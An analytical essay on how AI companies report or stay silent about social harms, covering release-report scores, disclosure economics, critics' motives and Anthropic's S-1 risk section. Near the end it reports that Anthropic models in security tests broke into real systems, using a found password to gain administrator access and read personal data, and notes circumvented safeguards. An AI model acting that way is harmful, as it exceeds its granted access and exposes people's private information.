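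In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied changes already under way at their own employer. They found that junior jobs' share of technical hiring fell while AI agents took on much more of the work. By August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring managers came to care more about independence and judgement and less about technical expertise.

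The study does not prove that the agents caused the change in hiring, and at a growing company the share of junior jobs may fall without their number falling. But Wilmers and colleagues go further than Amodei did in his essays, because they describe something that has already happened, at a named employer that uses its own product heavily.

### The promise to report shortfalls

On 9 July, in *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asked the public for its hardest questions about AI, including ones about jobs, families and society. It promised to track and report what it was doing about them, and to say openly where it might miss its own goals. It had already interviewed about 81,000 Claude users and asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears in a survey reported in June (Anthropic, 2026).

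No progress report under the hard-questions name seems to have appeared by early December. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to repeat every year. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she does not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, and that the company owes the public "an honest accounting". She then gives examples of benefits, including designing new proteins and helping with an Ebola outbreak. The Long-Term Benefit Trust wrote the closing commentary.

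Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* assesses the company against five goals that it wrote itself and lists on the report's page: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practice universal and backed by law, strengthening democracies, widening prosperity, and making sure the benefits reach everyone. A screenwriter who sent in a question about the value of creative work would have to guess which goal covers it. In July, Anthropic made a more specific promise, which it will have kept when the screenwriter can find the question, what the company did about it, and where it fell short.

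### OpenAI and the departures from its economic research team

OpenAI has studied its effects on society for years and has published findings unfavorable to its products. In 2023 its researchers estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, though this did not show that heavy use caused the loneliness. In September 2025 OpenAI's economists published a large study of what people use ChatGPT for, and the company introduced GDPval, a test of how well models perform real tasks from 44 occupations.

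Some of this research has shaped the tests that OpenAI runs before a release. In October 2025, when OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, it also announced that it would test future models for emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies. OpenAI offers no comparable link between its research on jobs and its release decisions. Such a link would be hard to design because no single model determines how many people employers hire.

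The dispute over OpenAI's independence concerns its economic research. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for much more capable AI, resigned, and his team's economists moved under the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Fortune (2024) described the change as part of OpenAI's shift from research to making money. Brundage wrote that a company could reasonably restrict what its researchers publish, and that he had helped write OpenAI's rules, but that the restrictions had become too much for him. His account shows that OpenAI had a process for reviewing publications.

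In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees had reportedly left over the matter, including Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, Cunningham told colleagues that the economic research team was more or less acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm.

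OpenAI rejected this description. It told WIRED that it had expanded its economic research since hiring a chief economist, and that the research covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had written to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI was more than a research institution and had to take responsibility for the outcomes of the technology it released by building solutions as well as pointing out problems.

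Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the findings that OpenAI chose not to publish. Former employees may also mistake ordinary editing for suppression. Kwon's reply is a reasonable view of what a company should do, but it could still allow the practice that Cunningham objected to. If OpenAI prefers to announce a problem together with a solution, it could delay publishing a finding about lost jobs for a long time.

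### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued for much broader testing than developers usually do. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed studying AI at three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and what it does to society and the environment once it is widely used. Some of this thinking also appears in Google's technical reports on the early Gemini models, which describe internal assessments of each model's likely benefits and harms to society. A company council reviewed these assessments.

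Google's control over publication has caused repeated disputes. Timnit Gebru's departure in December 2020 followed a dispute that began when managers asked her to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or take her name off it. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked some researchers to strike a positive tone. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish in general and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Some of its staff complained that unflattering results about Gemini had become difficult to publish. Google DeepMind pointed out that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Commercial secrecy probably explains much of the delay, but outside readers cannot tell whether a paper on harm was held back for that reason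 or because its findings were embarrassing.

Microsoft divides the work between its research laboratories and its Office of Responsible AI, which sets internal rules, reviews sensitive uses of AI and has contributed to an annual transparency report since 2024. The laboratories have published some findings that are unflattering to AI products. In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University found that those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. Another Microsoft team analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to estimate which occupations AI could affect most. Microsoft has also made cuts in this field, laying off a team in 2023 that had helped product designers apply its ethical principles.

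Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in the same year and moved most of the members to generative AI groups. It has nonetheless published unusually detailed figures on the energy use and carbon emissions from training its Llama models. Meta also took part in the most ambitious experiment in editorial independence at any of these companies, a study of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election. Outside academics had the final say over the content of the papers, and Meta could not veto a result just because it disliked it. Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, still concluded that the academics had "independence by permission", because Meta's staff handled the data and knew what was in it. None of the five companies appears to have given outsiders the same control over research on the effects of its AI models.

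### What developers report when they release a model

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to measure how much is missing from this research in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They collected the reports that developers published with 186 models, including system cards, technical papers and blog posts. They also collected 248 sources that appeared after the models' release. They describe these as third-party sources, but 17 came from developers and 20 mixed developers' results for their own models with results for other companies' models. The other 211 came entirely from outsiders.

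The researchers looked for seven subjects. Two concern what a model produces: stereotypes and other bias, and sensitive content such as hate speech. A third is unequal performance, as when a model works worse for speakers of one language than of another. The others are environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. For each subject, a report received a score from 0 to 3:

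- 0 if it did not cover the subject
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a sentence stating that the developer checks for bias
- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context

Two annotators scored 390 of the items independently to check whether they agreed. The researchers adapted the scale for environmental and financial costs, where a developer might report its hardware or the resources it used instead of a test result.

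Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. This comparison makes developers look somewhat worse than they are, because a developer's report scores zero for every subject it leaves out, while an outside study is scored only on the subjects it examines. The reports published with the models averaged about 0.56 and covered about a third of the possible subjects, so their average score on the subjects they did cover was about 1.7. Outsiders still gave more detail, but over half of the gap comes from subjects that developers skipped.

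The table shows how many of the 186 release reports covered each subject at all, and the average scores of five companies across the models in the study.

| Subject | Reports covering it | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
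| Environmental costs | 41% | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Data and moderation work | 8% | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Average of all seven | 33% | 0.51 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Anthropic has the lowest average of the five, although it now has an institute for research on society. The study's scope partly explains this. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on jobs, trust and inequality because these depend on how people use a model, so the Economic Index could not have raised Anthropic's score. They also finished collecting data in October 2025, before the Institute existed. But the Institute's agenda omits environmental costs and data work, where Anthropic scored zero, so the new research does not obviously fill these gaps.

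Meta's high score for environmental costs shows that a large company can publish such figures. xAI scored zero on every subject.

Reporting on environmental impact has clearly declined. The average score fell from above 2 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The early figures are based on only four or five models a quarter, some of them from academic projects whose members took pride in openness. But the researchers also found a significant decrease after the third quarter of 2023, when the samples were larger.

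The trend for bias is less certain. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and the researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, the average for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, the last in the study. The average for all seven subjects also more than doubled in that quarter, from 0.28 to 0.66. Eleven models are too few to establish a recovery, but the increase is a reason not to describe developers' reporting as steadily declining.

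The researchers interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One company interviewee told them that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, if they directly affect business figures, or if "regulation forces us". Another described the environment as "a touchy subject" on which companies preferred to report nothing. Interviewees also said that they lacked staff for the work and knew of no good method for several subjects. The sample is small and anonymous, but the collapse in environmental reporting fits unwillingness to report better than a lack of staff or methods, because developers had already shown that they knew how to do it.

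Reuel and colleagues measured whether a report gave details but did not judge the quality of the tests. Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, examined that quality in ten companies' audits of their own models. They found that the audits covered few realistic uses in education, creative work or public policy. The companies concentrated on stopping hostile users in imaginary situations, and often used AI models in place of the people a product might affect. Such a test can score highly for detail and still fail to detect that a chatbot treats a student worse because of her name.

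### What companies report after release

Many harms appear only once people are using a product. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies helped to found, examined what developers publish at that stage. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. These included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Pratt and Tanjaya divided good practice into 19 activities under four headings, and rated the progress of both the leading organisations and the rest since 2025.

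The leaders had made significant progress in publishing how people use their models, and moderate progress on societal impact research, reports of incidents and violations of their rules, and user feedback. The other organisations had made moderate progress on research and feedback but only limited progress on incidents. The published summary rates their progress on usage as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another.

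Pratt and Tanjaya concluded that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect employment, but not how often harms and serious incidents occur. Companies report how much child sexual abuse material they find, for example, but not how often people misuse their models in most other ways. They have warned about risks to people starting their careers, but Partnership on AI found no published research from them on the abuse of workers or on how they find the people who label their data. Many also ask users for feedback more readily on security problems than on other harms. Companies' safety statements show a similar pattern, describing criminal misuse in much more detail than harm to ordinary users.

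*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is a broader measure that scores companies on how much they disclose about how they build, test and release their models. Its researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from what they could find.

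Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that transparency fell in 2025 after rising the year before, and that the most capable models rarely come with results on tests of fairness and similar qualities. The fall is partly due to changes in measurement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* changed its questions and scored Chinese companies for the first time, so its scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. Its scores are better evidence that disclosure is patchy than that it is getting worse.

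### What only a developer can disclose

Outside researchers have done much to fill the gaps. Reuel and colleagues found 1,388 outside results on sensitive content and 465 on bias, counting each model that a study tested as a separate result. Anyone with access to a chatbot can send it thousands of prompts and compare the answers. Reuel and colleagues found no outside results on data and moderation work. Journalists have interviewed such workers, but only the developer knows how many people it employed through contractors, in which countries, on which tasks and at what pay.

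The same is true of a model's training data and the computing power and money spent on training it. Sometimes even the developer does not have all the facts. One interviewee complained that companies renting out computing power may not reveal the data center's postcode, and without a location nobody can work out the emissions, because some power grids rely far more on coal than others.

Conversations with chatbots are the other large body of private evidence. A university can recruit people to talk to Claude or ChatGPT, but only Anthropic or OpenAI can count how many of their millions of users appear to be in danger. Partnership on AI found that companies that host their own models can study such use without compromising privacy, and Anthropic has released a dataset for outside researchers. Researchers can use a shared dataset to check part of the company's work, but they cannot use it to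 estimate how common a harm is unless the company chose a representative sample of conversations.

When a company does not publish its results on stereotypes, outsiders can largely replace the missing detail. But if it publishes nothing about its data workers, its energy use or the number of users in distress, readers may find no reliable information on these subjects anywhere.

### The case for separate publications

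Companies can argue that specialist publications inform the public better than a safety statement could. The Economic Index has room for methods and data that would crowd out the rest of a risk report, and economists can check it and build on it. A company publishes a system card with each model, but employment changes over years in response to many models from several companies, so nobody could say in a system card how many jobs that one model will eliminate. The study of Anthropic's own hiring supports this argument, since it contains a more concrete admission than the company's essays or risk reports.

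This argument works well for jobs, public opinion and habits of thought, but less well for harms specific to one model. A developer can measure a model's biases before releasing it, record the energy used to train it, and count the people who labelled its data. The system card is a natural place for these facts, and customers often rely on its results when choosing a model. Few hospital administrators comparing chatbots will look for a separate paper on whether one of them gives worse answers about Black patients.

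The defence also depends on the specialist publication existing. A company that leaves discrimination out of its safety framework but refers readers to a detailed study of it has informed them well. Most companies have no such study of data workers.

Even good research may have little influence if a company leaves it out of its most important judgements. Anthropic left job losses out of its cost-benefit test in February. Its economists have since published evidence about junior hiring. The company could use that evidence in its next test and leave the methods and data in the specialist paper.

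## Why would a company admit some harms and stay silent about others?

AI companies publish detailed accounts of criminals misusing their models and almost nothing about the people who label their data. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when sellers reveal unfavourable facts they know about their products. In their accounts, the decision depends on what the seller would lose by speaking and what other people conclude from silence. Critics often attribute gaps like the one in AI companies' reporting to bad faith, but the economists' explanations do not depend on whether the seller means well.

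### Why silence looks like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why a seller who may stay silent but may not lie gains nothing by being vague, even as the only seller in the market. Its example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and anyone can count them afterwards. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

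The argument works for harm as well. Suppose a company's product does between 0 and 100 units of harm, with every level equally likely. The company knows the level, and the public values the company at 100 minus the harm it believes the product does. If people assume that a silent company does average harm, they value it at 50. Every company with harm below 50 then gains by publishing its figure. The companies that are still silent have harm between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so people value them at 25. Now companies with harm below 75 gain by publishing too. The average for the rest rises to 87.5, and this continues until every company has published except one with the maximum harm, which has nothing to gain or lose.

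Economists call this process unravelling. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture notes, works through the same halving for a firm that is up for sale and names two conditions. The first is that the firm always has the information and the market knows that it does. The second is that disclosure costs nothing.

Milgrom noticed a further assumption, that buyers can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of an AI company's safety statement can sometimes check a figure in it, but they can rarely check that nothing is missing. Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and a fully sceptical buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the least favourable fact reported. Safety statements also have limited space, but probably few of their readers are that sceptical.

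### What happens when disclosure has a cost

Now suppose that publishing the figure costs the company an amount c, measured on the same scale as the harm. The cost might come from testing, from lawsuits or from helping competitors. A company that publishes is worth 100 − h − c. A silent company is worth 100 minus the average harm of all silent companies. Companies with little harm gain most from publishing, so there is a cut-off t. Companies below it publish, and companies above it stay silent. Three steps give its value:

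1. The silent companies' harm lies evenly between t and 100, so their average is (t + 100)/2.
2. A company exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so 100 − t − c = 100 − (t + 100)/2.
3. This simplifies to t + c = (t + 100)/2. Doubling both sides gives 2t + 2c = t + 100, and therefore t = 100 − 2c.

| Cost of disclosure | Companies stay silent when harm exceeds | Average harm of silent companies | Value of a silent company |
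|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (all disclose) | – | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 25 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 50 | 0 (none disclose) | 50 | 50 |

When publishing has a cost of 10, a company with harm of 80 is worth 20 − 10 = 10 if it publishes and 100 − 90 = 10 if it does not. A company with harm of 85 would be worth only 5 if it published, so it stays silent. Each extra unit of cost widens the range of harm over which companies stay silent by two units, because the companies that stop publishing have less harm than those already silent and so improve the silent group's reputation.

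Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the same condition for any distribution of values. The idea goes back to the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia, who showed in 1983 that when the fixed cost of disclosure is higher, a company's news must be better before the company discloses it (Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

In this model the public correctly estimates, on average, how much harm silent companies cause, but it cannot tell a company with harm of 81 from one with harm of 99. The missing figures are also the worst ones, and people need those most if they want to avoid a product or demand a remedy.

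Companies do not always stay silent when disclosure has a cost. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show that if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, people may think so badly of a silent company that every company prefers to disclose despite the cost. They also let the cost vary between companies and assume that only the company knows its own. When they tested this on managers' earnings forecasts, they found many forecasts of bad news, which the classic models with a single known cost cannot explain. Smith suggests that managers may volunteer bad news because they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit if they reveal it late.

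### When the public cannot tell whether the company knows

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold facts whose release would not reduce their firm's earnings. One answer is that outsiders do not know whether a manager has the facts, and a manager who lacks them cannot prove it.

Suppose that disclosure is free again in the example, but one company in four has never measured its harm. These companies have nothing to publish, and their harm averages 50. Companies that know their harm now stay silent when it exceeds about 67. Those that stay silent have an average harm of about 83 and make up half of the silent group, with the companies that never measured making up the other half. The average for the whole group is therefore about 67, the level at which a company that knows its harm does equally well by publishing or staying silent. A company with harm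 of 90 benefits from staying silent because it can be mistaken for one that never measured.

If p is the share of companies that do not know their own level of harm, the cut-off is 100/(1 + √p). With one such company in nine, it rises to 75. If every company knows, it reaches 100 and unravelling is complete, so all of them publish. When the public cannot tell which companies know, those with the most harm to hide benefit from staying silent, even if publishing is free.

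In these examples, chance decides which companies have measured their products' risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, let companies choose whether to measure. They found that companies have more reason to measure when they can keep the result secret, because they can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. If the law makes them publish whatever they find, some choose not to measure, and customers assume their products carry average risk. Compulsory disclosure can therefore leave the public with less information, although it can also leave people better off, depending on the product. The difference between compulsory and voluntary disclosure disappears if companies must compensate customers for all harm regardless of fault, since customers then don't need to know the risk.

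That last result applies to customers. A family living beside a data center, or a graduate who can't find work, may never have bought anything from an AI company. They can't punish a company for staying silent by refusing to buy its product, so the pressure that drives unravelling is weaker for many of the harms critics raise.

### Which AI harms are cheap to admit?

Once journalists or academics have documented a harm, people already believe it is real, and nobody will mistake the company's silence for ignorance. Admitting the harm then changes few minds and does the company little harm, and it may earn the company some credit for candour. Companies therefore tend to admit what others have already shown, as disclosure theory would predict even for a company with no wish to deceive.

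A company does almost no damage to its reputation by staying silent about a harm that only it can measure. Outsiders do not know, for example, how often one chatbot deepens its users' delusions, or whether the developer has counted. The developer can choose not to count, or it can count and withhold a result it dislikes, and outsiders cannot tell which it has done.

The risk of admitting a harm also depends on who might use the admission. Someone hurt by a chatbot can quote the developer's words in court, and Anthropic has warned that people may use its statements about risk in litigation. A company's lawyers thus have more reason to delete a sentence about self-harm than one about human extinction, because nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. Admitting criminal misuse carries a risk somewhere in between, because somebody else is the main wrongdoer, and this may be why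 companies describe it in such detail.

A company can also lose by warning about future dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) argues that defenders learn from such a warning that they need to act, but competitors also learn that the company has made progress and may speed up to catch it. In Ding's model, companies with the largest lead lose most when rivals speed up, so they withhold dangerous findings more often than companies that are behind. But a company that cares only about preventing a shared accident will still warn if it expects the protection to outweigh the danger from a faster race.

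The theory fits some cases badly. When OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal planning among ChatGPT users, people were already arguing publicly about chatbots and suicide. Silence would have looked bad, but OpenAI could have responded without publishing a number. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have known about the lapse in its biological weapons filters before the company disclosed it. Under the simplest model, a company would have kept such an embarrassing fact quiet. But Anthropic's safety policy commits it to publishing risk reports, and a company that depends on a reputation for safety may lose more from a later leak than from disclosing the problem itself.

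### The motives critics allege

One of the critics' more specific explanations is that talk of catastrophe is good marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering enormous share sales, and that investors in the most valuable companies in history expect the most powerful technology in history. Saying that an AI could wipe out civilisation also suggests that it can handle routine work such as answering emails. Altman, quoted by Ding, made a similar charge against his competitor Anthropic when he called its presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

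Serazio, a professor of communication, thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", even if the risks are real. Because he does not accuse the executives of lying, his argument is hard to refute with evidence that they are sincere. But he still has to show that the warnings work as a sales pitch. He gives a plausible account of how investors think but does not measure whether they respond.

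*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, argues that this choice is tied to regulation. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, a tactic other industries copied. AI executives instead direct attention to possible future dangers. When several of them called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction made those problems look small and let companies claim that only the makers of AI could control it. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the language of the one-sentence extinction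 statement, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

This sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the warnings caused the policy change or that companies issued them for that purpose. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also given politicians new reasons to think about powerful AI. Kayser-Bril considers a secret plan unlikely and thinks the executives saw that the story was powerful and pushed ahead. He also notes that the nuclear industry has always played down the possibility of catastrophe. This weakens his case somewhat, because if industries usually protect their profits by minimising danger, one that advertises its danger is either following an unusual commercial strategy or saying what its leaders believe.

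In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a report announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls the AI equivalent "doom trolling". He argues that companies that believe their warnings must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, while those that don't are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

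The dilemma leaves out the position Amodei claims to hold, that stopping alone would leave the technology to people who would use it worse. That reasoning may be mistaken or self-serving and still be sincere. Newport wants AI companies to behave like normal sellers of consumer products, who explain the benefits of their tools and justify the harms. That would be an improvement if they described the harms fully, but cigarette companies were also normal sellers of a consumer product, and they spent decades disputing its harm.

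### How well does the evidence of sincerity answer them?

Alexander replies to all these charges with two kinds of evidence. The first is what company leaders believed before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a debate about the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he worked mainly on safety and hoped that the organisations developing AI could learn to cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent a catastrophic arms race.

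The second kind is the opinion of people who do not profit. If fear of AI were mainly a sales technique, we would expect it to be strongest among people with something to sell. Besides the 2024 survey of AI researchers, Alexander cites two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism that year. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not worried. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

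This is strong evidence that the industry did not invent the fear and that Amodei holds it. It is weaker evidence that company leaders as a group do. Hedley recalled that when he presented his plan, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. Alexander tells this story to show Amodei's sincerity, but it also shows that people at the top of one company had different priorities.

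Old beliefs also don't explain everything a company publishes now. Amodei's fears of 2013 account for Anthropic's warnings about losing control of AI, but not for its silence about data workers. A company's statements can be selective without anyone there lying. Its chief executive can sincerely fear extinction while its lawyers remove a paragraph about self-harm, its engineers decide not to measure water use and its press office picks the most flattering study for the front page.

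A sincere warning can have bad effects too. In Ding's model, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident as long as preventing the accident is the company's only reward. If outsiders also reward the company for warning, its warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce that risk, because it may issue some that provoke rivals more than they protect the public. Ding has subsidies in mind, but money from impressed investors would have the same effect. Serazio's sales pitch could therefore affect safety even if the company's executives fully believe it.

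### Innocent reasons for silence, and how to test them

Companies may also stay silent for reasons other than self-protection. Researchers who feared catastrophe founded Anthropic, and a firm with many biologists and security specialists will write more confidently about pathogens than about the labour market. Some harms, such as job losses, have uncertain causes, and a careful economist may be unwilling to give a figure. Verrecchia's later work, which Richardson also describes, suggests that imprecise evidence is also easier to withhold, because investors judge a company less harshly for withholding imprecise information than for withholding precise information. A company may also leave a subject to another team, a university or a government.

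CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests that a company may also stay silent because it is unsure what its audience wants. A developer that reports how often its chatbot refuses medical questions may please readers who worry about bad advice and annoy those who cannot afford a doctor. If it cannot predict which group will be louder, saying nothing is the cautious choice, and readers have no good reason to take its silence as proof of something terrible.

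These explanations lead to different expectations, which outsiders can check:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | The company starts reporting once it hires specialists |
| Uncertain causes | It is just as cautious about claiming benefits |
| Division of labour | It directs readers to another publication, and the facts are there |
| Cost of admission | It admits harms after outsiders expose them, and says less when lawsuits become likelier |
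| Marketing | It prefers dangers that make its product look powerful to faults that make it look bad |

A lack of expertise does not explain the decline in environmental reporting. Anthropic's disclosure about its filters counts against marketing as the only explanation, since admitting that it forgot to switch on a safeguard would not impress investors. Its study of junior hiring among its own staff fits the innocent explanation that companies report the harms they have the expertise to study, because the study came after its economic research team grew.

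The test for uncertain causes is probably the most revealing and the easiest to apply. Measuring how much AI raises productivity across an economy is about as hard as measuring how many jobs it destroys. If a company publishes a confident estimate of productivity gains but calls job losses too uncertain to discuss, caution alone doesn't explain its silence.

Outsiders need to know when a company's staff learned of a harm and when the company told the public to judge whether it was unaware of the harm or concealed it. A short gap suggests the company was checking the facts, while a two-year gap that ends the week after a newspaper investigation suggests concealment. Companies seldom publish the date their staff learned of a harm. Outsiders usually learn it from former employees, such as the economists who left OpenAI, or from documents that a court or regulator forces a company to hand over.

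## What do companies disclose when the law requires it?

Courts and regulators usually force a company to release documents after something has gone wrong. Securities law requires disclosure earlier, since a company must describe the risks of its shares before it sells them to the public. The main recent example in AI is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it made public on 26 October. The company had filed a confidential version on 1 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic priced the shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026) and announced two days later that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). Investors bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion.

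### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 69,800 words long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared it with those of other technology companies. The second-longest, from a quantum computing firm, had 50,400 words, and Meta's had 15,600. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, puts Anthropic's section at about 30% of the filing. Length is a poor measure of candour, however. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

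In its S-1 filing, Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies built and ran it without appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. The filing's wording supports his complaint, because an investor could not tell from it that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the people who are worried. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

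Anthropic was more guarded in a document written for investors than Amodei was in his essays for the public. This counts against the view that companies warn of extinction to impress investors. Anthropic's lawyers may have insisted on the cautious wording, but in that case the warnings were at least not a sales pitch that the company was eager to repeat when it could be held legally liable.

Anthropic was more direct about misuse and about the behaviour of its own models. It wrote that criminals had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. It admitted that people had circumvented its safeguards and might do so again. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Mills reports that in one case a model found a password,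 used it to gain administrator access, changed settings and read somebody's personal information. These statements reach the fourth step of acknowledgement, where a company concedes that its own product played a part.

Anthropic was vaguer about harm to society. It warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries, and it listed job displacement among the risks. It also wrote that data center construction had caused "public controversy and regulatory scrutiny" over the environment, land, water and electricity, and that new rules or charges could hurt its business (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It did not say whether the public's complaints were justified.

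### Why a prospectus counts other people's losses as the company's costs

The wording on data centers follows from the purpose of a prospectus. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Harm to people other than investors therefore belongs in the document only if it could expose the company to a lawsuit, a fine, new regulation or a loss of customers.

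Suppose that an AI product causes $1 billion of losses among people who never bought it. Most of them cannot prove what caused their loss, so there is only a 5% chance that a court makes the company pay, and it would then pay a tenth of the total. The expected cost is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $5 million every 40 minutes. A careful lawyer could leave the losses out of the prospectus without breaking any rule. This is easiest when the harm is very hard to trace, such as a job that an employer never advertised.

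Within these limits, the law does put pressure on companies to be truthful. Investors can sue if a prospectus contains a material falsehood or omits a required material fact. The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that this makes the filing different from Anthropic's earlier warnings, which did the company little harm and helped its brand. That is true, but shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk that the company left out, while hardly anyone sues over a risk that it exaggerated. Companies therefore tend to list every risk, so a warning is weak evidence of what their leaders believe.

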